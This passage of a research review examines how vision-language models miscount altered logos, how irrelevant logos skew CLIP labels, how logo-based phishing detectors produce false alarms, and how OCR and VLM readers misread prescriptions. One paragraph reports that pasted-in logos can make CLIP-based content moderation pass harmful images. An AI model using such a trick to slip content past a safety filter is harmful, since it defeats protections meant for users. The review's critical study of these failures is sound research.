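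The comparison with random dimensions shows that the effect depends on which 32 dimensions are deleted. The comparison would be more convincing if the random dimensions had values as large, on average, as the chosen ones, because deleting large values disturbs a model more. A sparse probe tends to keep one of several similar dimensions and drop the others, so the 32 it kept may not be the only ones involved.

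LLaVA can only invent a company's name from a symbol if it associates that symbol with the company, so the dimensions the probe found may signal a familiar brand. Zeroing them may therefore have reduced invented text simply by making LLaVA worse at recognising brands. That would also damage brand naming, which the team did not measure after the change. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't fully prove a cause. They also plotted LLaVA's internal vectors and found invented words such as "KFC" close to some of the visual tokens, but closeness doesn't show that one caused the other. All of this internal evidence comes from one open model, so it may not apply to the other three.

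### The fourth stripe

A model that infers a company's name from a familiar symbol might also infer the details of the design from it. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing models altered versions of familiar things and asking them to count the parts. The benchmark has 1,392 images across seven subjects, including five-legged dogs, flags with an extra stripe and chessboards with a missing piece.

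Image generators altered the logos of three car brands and two shoe brands and placed them on realistic cars and shoes. People checked the results and rejected poor ones. The generators had trouble with the task; for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five. The set's 207 logo images are only 69 different pictures, each in three sizes.

The questions were neutral, such as how many white stripes there are on the logo of the left shoe. These are the shares of correct answers, in per cent, for five models from 2025:

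| Model | Altered shoe logos | Altered car logos | Average of all seven subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80 | 0.00 | 16.02 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.15 | 0.00 | 16.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.36 | 1.11 | 13.88 |
| o3 | 21.01 | 1.11 | 18.50 |
| o4-mini | 27.54 | 0.00 | 20.25 |
| Mean | 17.57 | 0.44 | 17.05 |

About 93% of answers about altered logos gave the number in the original design. All five models answered three points for a car emblem with a fourth point added to its star.

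The 17.05% average slightly overstates the models' performance because one of the seven subjects consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions. The models scored 50.87% on those, about what they would get by guessing. The other six subjects average 11.4%.

Vo and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the altered version was the original, which is the part of the study closest to authentication. Across all seven subjects, the models answered correctly for every original but for only 25.11% of the altered versions. In one example, o3 counted four stripes on a shoe but answered "Yes" when asked whether the logos were Adidas logos. It may have missed the extra stripe the second time, or it may have taken the question to be about which brand the design suggests, in which case "Yes" is defensible. Asking whether the logo differs in any way from the official design would remove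 the ambiguity.

### Remembering or miscounting

Models could fail this test because they answer from memory or because they can't count the parts. A better prompt might help with the first problem but not the second.

All five models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. This shows that they have learned the originals, but not that they can count. A model that has memorized that Adidas uses three stripes can answer without using the image. A better control would be a plain shoe with four stripes and no resemblance to a known brand.

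Two results are good evidence that memory plays a part. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the image lowered average accuracy by another 4.49 points. Removing the background, such as the shoe or car around a logo, raised accuracy by 21.09 points to 38.14% and reduced the share of answers that gave the usual number from 75.70% to 35.12%.

But only about half of the answers that stopped matching the usual number became correct. Other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, so the models also had trouble counting. An experiment with five-legged and three-legged animals also suggests this. The team showed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini two labelled example pictures and warned them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%. o4-mini gave the usual number in only 13% of cases, down from 97%, but it was right in only 8.30%, so most of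 its answers were wrong in other ways.

The team also trained simple classifiers to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, using internal vectors from different stages of a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. The classifiers were right in 95.26% of cases before the projector, 91.24% after it and 89.08% at the last layer of the language model. The model's own answers were right in 49.71% of cases, and it gave "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

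The information about the fifth leg therefore passed through the projector almost intact, and most of it remained at the last layer. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the vision encoder detects, but their own control weakens that conclusion. When they asked the same model to tell four plain rectangles from five, it was right in only 65.52% of cases, although a classifier trained on the encoder's output reached 99.42%. Popular belief could not have misled the model here, because plain rectangles have no usual number. The model apparently fails to use much of the information it has, and a strong expectation makes this worse.

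Car logos may be difficult partly because the emblem takes up a small part of each picture. With the largest images, o4-mini got 13.24% of logo questions right, compared with 9.31% across all three image sizes. The study has no human scores for logos. People who saw altered animal pictures for two seconds counted the legs correctly in 93.75% of them, but an extra point on a small car emblem could be harder to see than an extra leg on a dog.

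### Attempts to make models look more closely

Instructions helped very little. Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised accuracy across the seven subjects by 1.87 points, and asking them to check their answers raised it by 2.70. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they asked Qwen2.5-VL to look at altered text again.

Asking the same question several times does not protect against these errors either, because a model can confidently repeat the same wrong answer. Vo and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini five times on each question. The models gave their most common answer about 93% of the time, but only 18% of their answers were right. When asked, they rated their confidence at 91% on average.

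Zooming in looks more promising, although the evidence for logos is limited. In the ChatGPT interface, o4-mini could crop and enlarge the picture with Python code. It did so for only 10.87% of the logo questions (about 15) and answered 68.75% of those correctly, compared with 15.63% of all logo questions. Tool use was optional, so o4-mini may have enlarged mainly the logos where it had already detected something odd. A fair test would require it to enlarge every logo.

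Accuracy rose to about 40% as the number of reasoning tokens increased, then declined. The researchers attribute the decline to overthinking, but a model may also reason longest about the pictures it finds hardest. Separating these explanations would require testing the model on the same questions with different reasoning limits.

Training models to point at each object before counting helped far more with animals than with logos. Moondream-2B, a small model that returns the position of everything it counts, scored 74.36% on the altered animals but only 16.91% on the altered logos. Molmo-72B, a much larger model that can also point, scored 48.90% on the animals and 9.18% on the logos. Legs are separate objects with space between them, while the stripes and curves of a logo are much smaller and close together. A model meant to detect counterfeits would need to be tested on logos, because success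 at counting in general doesn't carry over to them.

### What newer models do

The same benchmark includes two models released after the original five. GPT-5 scored 14.95% on altered logos and 30.72% across all seven subjects. Most of the improvement in its average came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.72%. Grok-4 scored 7.84% on logos and 17.71% overall, no better than the older o3 and o4-mini.

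*Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026) found a similar weakness in GPT-5 on a different set of altered images. GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly for unaltered images but only 15.1% for altered ones, and in 84.5% of the altered cases it gave the answer that would normally be right. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.1% and 19.5%. The effect depended heavily on the subject. On industrial images, GPT-5 scored higher on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%), so familiar expectations evidently do not always mislead it.

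Test settings can make a new model look worse than it is in use. *CounterCount* (2026) tests models, including Gemma-4-31B, on 554 pairs of original and altered images, with reasoning off by default and answers limited to 128 tokens. These settings make the comparison between models fairer, but a company could deploy the same model with reasoning on and a zoom tool.

The strongest models may already do far better. AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that compiles benchmark scores, lists ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro at 83.6% on a test it calls "Vlmsarebiased", apparently the benchmark from Vo and colleagues. A score on such a list is weak evidence, and a high average could still hide a low score on logos, as it partly does for GPT-5. The benchmark's images are also public, so they could be in the training data. Still, 17.05% is probably a poor estimate of what the best models of late 2026 can do.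 Testing them on newly altered logos would give better evidence than retesting them on the published ones.

### Irrelevant logos that change a label

Logos can also affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with them. *SLANT* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2024) studied this mainly in CLIP, an older kind of vision-language model that doesn't generate text. CLIP scores how well an image matches each of several written labels and picks the highest-scoring one. Many generative VLMs, including LLaVA, use CLIP or a similar model as their vision encoder.

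In one example, a colourful logo led CLIP to label a photograph of a parking meter as a traffic light. The logo contained no traffic light, but its colours were probably enough to raise that label's score. Overall accuracy on everyday objects fell as the number of logos pasted into the corners of the pictures increased, up to four.

Some logos also changed how the models described people. Qraitem and colleagues showed CLIP photographs of faces and had it choose between pairs of adjectives such as "greedy" and "generous". Adding certain logos made it choose the negative word much more often. The same logos affected LLaVA, so its language model did not fully correct the encoder's error. They also found that added logos could cause CLIP-based content-moderation systems to let harmful images through.

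Randomly chosen logos had little effect in any of these tests. The problem is therefore limited to particular associations a model learned in training, and an ordinary accuracy test could easily miss it. The team points out that these associations can change with each new training set. So results for the 2024 versions of CLIP don't identify which logos would mislead a current model.

The team tested two remedies that need no retraining. The first takes five crops of the image, one from each corner and one from the centre, adds a mirrored copy of each, and averages the label scores:

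final score = (score for crop 1 + … + score for crop 10) / 10.

If a logo raises the wrong label's score by 5 points but appears in only one crop and its mirrored copy, the average rises by just 1 point. The second remedy finds logos with a detector called OWLv2 and covers them with black rectangles.

Cropping generally worked better for recognising objects. Masking worked better where the meaning depended on words and pictures spread across the image, because cropping could cut some of them off. For the adjectives, the two methods worked about equally well with CLIP, but cropping worked better with LLaVA. Neither restored the original performance in every case. Masking also depends on the detector finding the logo, and it is no use when the logo is what the system needs to identify.

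## Deciding whether a web page is phishing from its logo

A phishing page imitates a company's website so that visitors will type in a password or card number. One common way to detect such pages is to identify the brand from the logo, then check whether that brand owns the page's address. If a page shows the PayPal logo above a login form but PayPal doesn't own the address, the page is almost certainly phishing.

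### The brand-and-domain rule

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PhishAgent*, write the rule as a formula. A page is phishing if

b ∈ B and d ∉ D.

Here b is the brand the page appears to belong to, and B is the set of brands the system knows. The page's domain, d, is the part of its address that identifies the site, such as "paypal.com", and D is the set of legitimate domains the system has looked up. The system treats every other page as legitimate.

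In the simplest version, D contains only the domains of brand b. The table applies that version to two invented pages.

| Page | Brand the model names | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake PayPal login | PayPal | Correct alert |
| Fake PayPal login | Microsoft | Correct alert, wrong brand |
| Fake PayPal login | None, or an unknown name | Missed phishing page |
| Honest shop that accepts PayPal | The shop's own name | Correct pass |
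| Honest shop that accepts PayPal | PayPal | False alarm |

If the model names the wrong brand on a phishing page, the page is usually still flagged, because the wrong brand, such as Microsoft, doesn't own the address either. The same mistake on an honest page causes a false alarm. If the model names no brand, an honest page is unaffected, but a phishing page gets through. In the earlier dispensing example, by contrast, a failed lookup stopped the system.

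The model can wrongly flag the shop as phishing without hallucinating. The PayPal logo is on the page, but the model wrongly treats it as an attempt to pass as PayPal's site. News articles, advertisements and "Sign in with Google" buttons can cause the same error.

Some systems flag a page only if it also asks for a password or other credentials. *KnowPhish* (2024) tested this condition on web traffic from Singapore. It reduced the number of wrongly flagged pages from 130 of 873 to 18 of 699, but the detector also missed 62 phishing pages that it had caught without the condition. An honest shop with its own login form could still be wrongly flagged.

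### Where the errors come from

*KnowPhish* also examined its detector's mistakes on 5,000 phishing and 5,000 legitimate pages. The detector matched logos against a database of brands and used GPT-3.5, a text-only model, to find brand names in the page's source code. It wrongly flagged 97 legitimate pages. In 44 cases it identified the wrong brand, and in 42 the database did not list the page's legitimate domain. In most of the others it made familiar mistakes, such as mistaking an advertisement's logo for the site's own.

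Even with perfect logo identification, many of the false alarms would therefore have remained. Large companies own many domains, and the team could find the registered owner for at most 27% of the popular domains it used.

The detector missed 655 phishing pages. It found no brand in 54% of them and wrongly classified another 30% as not asking for credentials. The rest imitated brands missing from the base.

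Naming brands more accurately does not necessarily catch many more phishing pages. Replacing GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-2-7B lowered accuracy at extracting brands from 84% to 62% on a sample of 400 pages, but the share of phishing pages caught fell only from 86.9% to 85.4%. The logo matcher presumably found many of the brands anyway, and some wrong names would still have led to a correct alert.

### Logos, screenshots and addresses compared

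In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, Ji and Kim (2025) tested how well newer models name the brand that a phishing page imitates. They started with 445,011 addresses reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, between January and September 2024. Their crawler reached two thirds of the pages. They focused on the 200 most common brands, grouped similar screenshots and kept up to three from each group. After two people checked the labels, 19,131 pages imitating 253 brands remained.

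The basic prompt asked for the most likely brand and some objective evidence, with "Unknown" as the answer if the model was uncertain. These are the shares of brands named correctly, in per cent:

| Model | Logo | Screenshot | Address | Logo and address | Screenshot and address |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (001) | 83.73 | 94.41 | 29.46 | 87.32 | 94.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.72 | 93.95 | 28.81 | 86.57 | 93.76 |
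| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 80.14 | 91.01 | 14.13 | 80.47 | 86.54 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B Instruct | 79.05 | 87.67 | 25.04 | 71.84 | 59.68 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 75.90 | 84.05 | 19.20 | 79.07 | 80.06 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 78.51 | 77.86 | 23.20 | 80.33 | 72.83 |

The figures are averages over five temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its tokens. The exception is GPT-4.1, which Ji and Kim ran only at temperature zero to save money. Newer versions have since replaced most of these models.

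Gemini scored almost 11 points lower on logos than on screenshots, but about 11% of the pages had no logo, so the lower score doesn't mean that it read logos badly. If all of its correct answers came from pages with a logo, it named the brand on 94% of those pages. However, the scoring was generous, because the team cropped up to three possible logos from each page and counted the page as correct if Gemini named the right brand from any of them.

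Adding the address to the screenshot made almost no difference to Gemini's and GPT-4.1's scores but lowered Llama's by 28 points. When Llama was given both inputs, about half of its failures were refusals. At temperature zero, it named 63% of the brands correctly, or about 78% if the refusals are left out. That is still well below its 89% with the screenshot alone, so the address seems to have caused wrong answers as well as refusals. A system that uses the brand-and-domain rule needs the address for the lookup but doesn't have to show it to the VLM.

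Some of the wrong answers were plausible brands. GPT-4.1 mistook a fake Facebook page for CBS News because of the text on it, and a Facebook logo for Microsoft because of its colours and style. Words for colour and style appeared in 96% of all GPT-4.1's answers about logos and 85% of its wrong ones, so they are no sign of an error. Ji and Kim nevertheless use the 85% figure to link logo errors in general to colour and style.

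The team calculated the brand scores only on phishing pages, so the scores don't show how often a model gives a legitimate page the wrong brand, which is the error that matters most for false alarms. For a fake PayPal page, the answers "Unknown" and "Microsoft" also count as equally wrong, although the rule would miss the page with the first answer and flag it with the second.

### False alarms when a model decides directly

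Ji and Kim did report false alarms for a different method, in which the model sees the address, screenshot and source code and directly labels the page as phishing, legitimate or uncertain. The table also includes Phishpedia, an older system that matches logos against a list of brands and then applies the brand-and-domain rule. Its figures come from a version with a longer list.

| System | Phishing pages flagged | Honest pages flagged (of 243) | Honest pages called uncertain |
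| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.86% | 7 (2.88%) | 54 (22.22%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.47% | 15 (6.17%) | 11 (4.53%) |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 70.06% | 16 (6.58%) | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.21% | 3 (1.23%) | 75 (30.86%) |
| Phishpedia | 43.17% | 3 (1.23%) | 0 |

Phishpedia had few false alarms but missed more than half of the phishing pages, nearly always because no logo matched closely enough. GPT-4.1 caught far more of them, but someone would have to check the 22% of legitimate pages it was uncertain about.

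The false-alarm rates are imprecise because the test included only 243 legitimate pages. GPT-4.1's true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. These pages also came from the brands' official websites, so the test hardly covers shops that accept PayPal or articles about banks.

### Retrieving candidates from 20,000 brands

PhishAgent, an earlier design, gives the model a list of possible brands and checks the model's answer against outside sources. The list comes from the KnowPhish knowledge base, which holds the names, aliases, logos and domains of about 20,000 brands.

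PhishAgent first crops the logo from the screenshot and removes irrelevant code from the page's source. CLIP, the image-and-label model from the section on logos, then turns the logo and the source text into one vector each. PhishAgent combines them as

page vector = Norm(w₁ × text vector + w₂ × logo vector),

where w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights and Norm scales the result to length 1. It makes a vector for each brand in the same way, from the brand's names and logo. The similarity between page and brand is the dot product of their vectors. If the page vector is (0.8, 0.6), PayPal's is (0.6, 0.8) and DHL's is (1, 0), PayPal scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and DHL 0.80, so PayPal ranks higher. Cao and colleagues trained CLIP further so that the brand a page imitates would score higher than randomly chosen ones.

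A language model receives the best matches along with the page's text and domain. It can choose one of the matches, name another brand or answer "Not Identifiable". A second model looks for a brand in the screenshot only if the answer is "Not Identifiable". If it finds none, the page is not flagged as phishing.

PhishAgent also searches the web for the page's domain and for the brand, and adds the domains it finds to D. The page passes if its domain is among them, even if the model named the wrong brand. If the domain is not among them and the brand is known, PhishAgent flags the page. If the language model took an unknown brand from the text, a model checks the screenshot before the final decision.

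Cao and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Their percentages work out to these numbers for 2,000 phishing and 2,000 honest pages:

| Version | Phishing pages caught | Honest pages flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete system | 1,941 | 97 |
| Without the brand base | 1,942 | 149 |
| Without searching for the page's domain | 1,997 | 612 |
| Without the model that first looks for a brand in the screenshot | 1,503 | 68 |

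The brand base prevented 52 false alarms, while searching for the page's domain prevented 515. The search also suppressed 56 correct alerts. It probably prevented so many false alarms because the legitimate pages came from the 50,000 most popular domains, which search engines nearly always list, so it might not help a new or very small business.

A brand base can correct a name that the model gets nearly right, for example by listing both "DBS" and "DBS Bank" as names for the same company. It can also supply brands that the model doesn't know. That may be why PhishAgent was 94.3% accurate on a set of local pages from Singapore, compared with 83.5% for a system that asked GPT-4o directly, while the two were almost equally accurate on pages imitating mostly international brands.

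If the model names a real brand but the wrong one, the knowledge base can't correct it. "Microsoft" is a valid entry whether the model read it correctly or guessed it from the colours. The knowledge base also can't show whether a logo identifies the site or a payment method the site accepts.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a small false-alarm rate causes trouble when phishing is rare. Suppose a system checks 10,000 pages, of which 100 are phishing. It catches 94 of them. It also gives a wrong brand to 1% of the 9,900 honest pages, and each of these wrong brands leads to an alert, so there are 99 false alarms. The precision, or share of alerts that are right, is

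94 / (94 + 99) = 48.7%.

More than half of the alerts are wrong, although the system catches 94% of phishing pages and handles 99% of honest ones correctly.

Phishing can be much rarer than this. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025), in *PhreshPhish*, built test sets in which it makes up between 0.05% and 5% of pages, to match real use more closely. The same error rates would give these results at each end of that range:

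| Phishing pages in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 470 | 95 | 83% |
| 100 | 94 | 99 | 49% |
| 5 | 4.7 | 100 | 4% |

The 1% in the example is realistic. The 44 wrong brands among *KnowPhish*'s 5,000 legitimate pages are 0.9%, not counting the false alarms from missing domains. PhishAgent wrongly flagged 4.85% of legitimate pages in the test above. In the example, it would catch 97 of the 100 phishing pages but raise about 480 false alarms, for a precision of 17%. Cao and colleagues reported a precision of 95% because half of their test pages were phishing.

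Recognising more of the brands on phishing pages would barely improve precision. If the system in the example caught all 100 phishing pages, its precision would rise only to 50%. Halving the rate at which it reports a wrong brand on an honest page would raise precision to 66%. For 90% of alerts to be right, the system could wrongly flag only about 10 of the 9,900 honest pages, or 0.1%. Requiring stronger evidence for an alert would reduce false alarms but miss more phishing, so the best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

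False alarms can block customers from an honest company's website. They also take up the time of security staff. According to *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025), these staff already struggle to pick out real threats among so many alerts.

### A later test on links from social media

In *MemoPhishAgent*, Chen, Kafai and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 2,765 suspicious links from social media and forums, 516 of which led to phishing. One detector, PhishLLM, applies the brand-and-domain rule using a language model's knowledge instead of a fixed brand database. It caught 72% of the phishing pages, the same share as on an older test set that was half phishing, but its precision was 35%, compared with about 92% on the older set.

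The lower share of phishing explains only part of this drop. If the error rates had stayed the same, precision would have fallen to about 73%. PhishLLM must also have flagged a larger share of the legitimate pages, perhaps because shopping and promotional pages on social media often show other companies' logos.

Chen and colleagues' own system, which Amazon uses, relies on more than the brand rule. It can read the page, examine the screenshot with Claude 3 Sonnet, search the web and follow links, and it chooses each step based on what it has found. They report that it had a precision of 93% and caught 91% of the phishing pages. The published F1 score is 90%, but it should lie between those two figures, so at least one of the three must be wrong.

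The system also stores its past decisions. When it finds enough similar cases, it returns the majority verdict without a new investigation, which Chen and colleagues say should reduce hallucinations. A majority vote helps only if the earlier errors varied. If the model had repeatedly taken the same payment logo for the site's own, the vote would repeat the mistake. An outside service checks the pages that the system flags, so it can catch false alarms but not missed phishing pages.

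## Reading medicine names and doses

Like a phishing detector, software that checks prescriptions looks up the name it reads, so if it misreads the name, it retrieves information about the wrong medicine. It may then give a false warning, set a wrong reminder or wrongly clear the prescription.

For example, clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, has a documented interaction with omeprazole, a stomach medicine. If a prescription lists both, these are some possible results:

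| What happens to the omeprazole line | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The software reads it correctly | Correct warning |
| The software reads a medicine that doesn't interact with clopidogrel | False clearance |
| The software overlooks the line | False clearance |
| The software marks the line as unreadable | No clearance until someone checks |

The opposite error, reading a harmless medicine as omeprazole, causes a false warning.

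### A Bangladeshi app that looks for interactions

*An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (Abdullah and Mamun, 2026) describes an Android app for rural clinics in Bangladesh, where doctors write prescriptions by hand. The app photographs a prescription, finds the medicine lines, and has the doctor confirm them. It then reads each line, finds the medicine's active ingredients in a dictionary of 27,880 brands, and looks up every pair of ingredients in a table of 190,421 interactions.

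The reader is pipeline OCR, not a VLM. One small network finds the lines, and another, with 1.65 million parameters, scores the characters using CTC, as PP-OCRv6 does. The app then calculates how well each brand name in the dictionary fits the image. Its confidence in a set of ingredients is

confidence = total likelihood of brands with those ingredients / total likelihood of all brands.

Suppose the likelihood is 0.006 for Rosumax, 0.003 for Rosuva and 0.001 for all other brands together. Rosumax and Rosuva have the same ingredients, so their likelihoods are added, and the confidence is 0.009/0.010, or 90%. The app accepts a reading automatically at 99.5% or above. Between 90% and 99.5% it prompts the doctor with "Is this X?", and below 90% it leaves the line for the doctor to check.

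The test used 165 lines from 30 photographed prescriptions. One author typed out the correct text and found that 21 lines were unreadable and 23 were not medicines. Among the other 121 lines, 32 (26%) had names that were not brands in the dictionary, including abbreviations and misspellings. The app accepted the right ingredients for 32 of the remaining 89 lines and the wrong ones for two.

The count of two errors is probably optimistic. Abdullah and Mamun originally chose the cutoff to keep wrong acceptances below 5% on a separate set of lines, which gave a cutoff of 98%. After that cutoff let through seven wrong readings in the test, they tightened the limit to 2%, which raised the cutoff to 99.5%. They disclose the change, but it means the test influenced the cutoff. Even without this problem, two errors in 89 lines are compatible with a true error rate from 0.6% to 7.8%.

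The error rate also leaves out some of the readings the app accepted. The published acceptance rate works out to 46 of the 165 lines, but only 34 of these were among the 89 scored lines. The other 12 must have been unreadable lines, lines that were not medicines, or names missing from the dictionary. Some may have led to the right ingredients, for example if the doctor had misspelled a brand. Abdullah and Mamun state that names missing from the dictionary always go to a manual check, but the formula doesn't ensure this. It compares only the brands in the dictionary, so a wrong brand can score above 99.5% when the right one is missing.

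### Paracetamol accepted as morphine

In one case, the app accepted "Napa" syrup, a paracetamol brand, as "MSL 10mg/5ml", which is morphine. This set off three false warnings about interactions with morphine.

The error meets the definition of a hallucinated reading, although the app contains no language model. The dictionary limits the output to real brands, so a misreading that would otherwise be gibberish becomes the name of another medicine. Training also added a bias, similar to that of a language prior, which made the app accept both right and wrong ingredients more often for names it had seen. On a separate benchmark of 780 handwritten words, it accepted a wrong ingredient for 7.6% of the words whose names had appeared in its training data and 1.8% of the others. It accepted the right ingredient for 52.1% and 33.8%, respectively.

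If the model misreads paracetamol as morphine, the doctor who has just prescribed it will probably notice the warning about morphine. A wrong ingredient that interacts with nothing else on the page is more dangerous because the app may clear the prescription. The app shows "Good to go" only if it has resolved every line and found no interaction or past reaction. In a simulated session with 30 prescriptions, it cleared two, gave warnings on seven and did not clear the other 21 because they had unreadable lines.

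That rule covers only the lines the app has found. Its line finder missed 39% of the marked lines in the test, and the doctor has to add missed lines by hand. A correct reading can also lead to a false clearance, because 48% of the ingredients in the dictionary don't appear in the interaction table.

### A wrong suggestion that a person confirmed

One author played the doctor in the simulated session and answered 28 "Is this X?" questions, accepting ten suggestions and rejecting 18. At least one accepted suggestion was wrong. The app suggested "Relaxo", a brand of the muscle relaxant dantrolene, for the line "Rolac 25", a brand of the painkiller ketorolac. The author answered "Yes", and the app gave a false warning about dantrolene and pregabalin.

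The author had built the app and labelled the test images, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the mistake. Abdullah and Mamun acknowledge that seeing a suggested name may influence how a person reads the handwriting. Ten approvals by one person are far too few to estimate how often doctors would make the same mistake, but they show that a confirmation step can let errors through.

A wrong confirmation can also affect later visits. After the evaluation, Abdullah and Mamun added a history so that the app can compare new prescriptions with medicines from the previous 30 days. The history stores every reading that the app accepts or the doctor confirms, so it would have stored both the morphine and the dantrolene, even though they say that nothing guessed enters it.

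### How VLMs replace medicines and ingredients

VLMs can replace one medicine's name with another's even when the handwriting is fairly neat. For *Comparative evaluation of handwriting recognition by large language models*, Jacobs, Beca and colleagues (2026) asked 33 pharmacists and pharmacy technicians at a Dutch hospital to copy lists of ten medicines by hand. They gave photographs of the lists to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, all old models by late 2026. The median scores were 34, 38 and 38.5 out of 40.

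In a few cases, a model misread ciprofloxacin 500 mg, an antibiotic, as gliclazide 30 mg, a diabetes medicine. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the model misread the dose and then chose a medicine that fitted it, because ciprofloxacin doesn't come in a 30 mg form. But the study didn't test which error came first, so the model might equally have misread the name and then chosen a dose that suited gliclazide. A check for impossible doses would have caught "ciprofloxacin 30 mg" but not "gliclazide 30 mg", which exists.

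Complicated instructions caused more errors than simple ones. GPT-4.1 misread 3% of dose and frequency fields in simple entries, compared with 27% in entries with specific times and 35% in those that said to take the medicine "as needed".

*RxScribe Bench* (September 2026) provides evidence on newer models. It covers 200 real outpatient prescriptions from India, which the company Zstate AI gave to each of four models three times. These are some of the results:

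| Model | Score on the medicine table | Invented medicines and wrong ingredients per reading | Blank fields filled in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 57.8% | 1.00 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.1% | 0.88 | 17.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 49.5% | 0.74 | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.1% | 0.92 | 20.7% |

The last column covers the whole prescription, including fields such as the patient's history and the clinic's details. If a model outputs text for a field that is blank on the page, it has clearly hallucinated that text.

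The third column is harder to interpret because it combines invented medicines with wrong active ingredients for medicines that were on the page. The company reports that wrong ingredients were more common but doesn't give separate figures. Prescriptions usually show only the brand, so the model has to supply the ingredient from memory and can get it wrong even when it reads the brand correctly. A system could avoid many of these errors by using the VLM only to read the brand and looking up the ingredient in a registry, as the Bangladeshi app does.

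### Where a phone app loses medicines

A system's final score doesn't show which component caused its errors. In *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, Jayaraman (2026) looked for the source of errors in an app that turns a photographed prescription into cards, which the user can convert into reminders.

The October 2026 version contained no VLM. PaddleOCR read the page, and the app rejected the photograph if the average OCR confidence was below 0.87. Gemma 3 270M, a small language model that received only the text, then picked out the medicines, and a set of rules removed suggestions that the text didn't support.

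Jayaraman photographed 15 invented prescriptions, six printed and nine in the author's handwriting. Counting each medicine once per photograph, there were 76 to find, 31 printed and 45 handwritten.

Jayaraman saved each photograph and the text PaddleOCR had read from it, then ran different versions of the app on the same saved input. The camera, lighting and OCR therefore could not have caused any differences between the versions' answers. Jayaraman also ran the October version three times on every photograph and got identical output each time, which ruled out random variation.

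Earlier tests on separate sets of photographs had suggested that the app found fewer medicines with PaddleOCR than with the older Tesseract. On identical photographs, the app found 8% of the medicines with PaddleOCR and 3% with Tesseract. The difference could still be due to chance, but Jayaraman withdrew the earlier claim.

The October version found only six of the 76 medicines, and all six were printed. Of the 45 handwritten ones, 30 were in photographs that the app rejected, and another 13 had names that never appeared in the OCR text. Only two reached Gemma in readable form. Gemma caused most of the losses on the printed pages, missing 22 medicines because it selected other text, such as the clinic's name or the word "Tab.". Qwen3-0.6B, a larger text-only model, found 28 of the 31 printed medicines but none of the handwritten ones.

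A programming error explained much of the trouble with handwriting. The app cut out each line with an upright rectangle, so a crop of a sloping line was mostly empty space. Jayaraman corrected this and then replaced Gemma with Qwen2-VL-2B, a VLM that rereads the prescription lines from the image before picking out the medicines. These are the results for the 45 handwritten medicines:

| Version | Names in the text | Medicines found without the confidence cutoff | Medicines found with it |
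| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, original crops | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma, corrected crops | 34 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, corrected crops | 34 | 24 | 12 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, with rereading | 42 | 41 | 20 |

In the second and third rows, both models worked from PaddleOCR's text. Qwen2-VL did better there because it picked out the right words, although a different prompt may also have helped. Its ability to read images helped only in the last row, where it found 17 more medicines without the cutoff. Qwen3-0.6B found three with the corrected crops and the cutoff, but it also produced six wrong names.

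With printed pages included, the final version found 51 of the 76 medicines and suggested no wrong names. It took about a minute per photograph. Jayaraman chose the changes after seeing how the app failed on these same photographs, and all the handwriting came from one person. The experiment therefore provides good evidence of where this app lost medicines, but little evidence of how well the new version would read other people's prescriptions.

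### What a check against the OCR text can catch

The app keeps a medicine name only if it appears in the OCR text on a line that also has a dose or a word such as "Tab". This check can catch a name that the language model invented or took from the clinic's heading.

Jayaraman reports that the full set of rules reduced the number of wrong names from 45 to one without removing a correct medicine. However, the version that produced 45 also lacked the confidence cutoff, so the reduction can't be attributed to the rules alone. The remaining wrong name was "TAB ACEC2OFENAC", a garbled version of aceclofenac. It passed because the OCR text contained the same error.

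The check compares the name with the OCR text, not with the paper. If OCR had turned "Napa" into "MSL", the check would have found "MSL" in the text and accepted it. Looking names up in a registry would stop "ACEC2OFENAC" but not "MSL", which is a real brand.

Requiring an exact match can also remove correct names. After the crops improved, Gemma twice gave the correct name "Nitrofurantoin", but the app rejected it because the OCR text contained "Nitrofurantonin". Jayaraman then tried allowing up to two wrong letters in names of eight letters or more. This recovered nitrofurantoin but let through "CETI R121 NE" when Qwen3-0.6B picked out the medicines. It could also accept a different medicine, since "nifedipine" and "nimodipine" differ by two letters.

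The check may be even weaker in the version with the VLM. That version found 41 handwritten medicines, although PaddleOCR's text contained only 34 of the names, so the check apparently accepted names that only the VLM had read. In that case, the VLM supplied both the name and the text used to check it, so a hallucinated name could pass. No wrong names passed in this test, but the prescriptions contained only common medicines. Checking against PaddleOCR's text instead would be more independent but would probably have removed about seven correct names.

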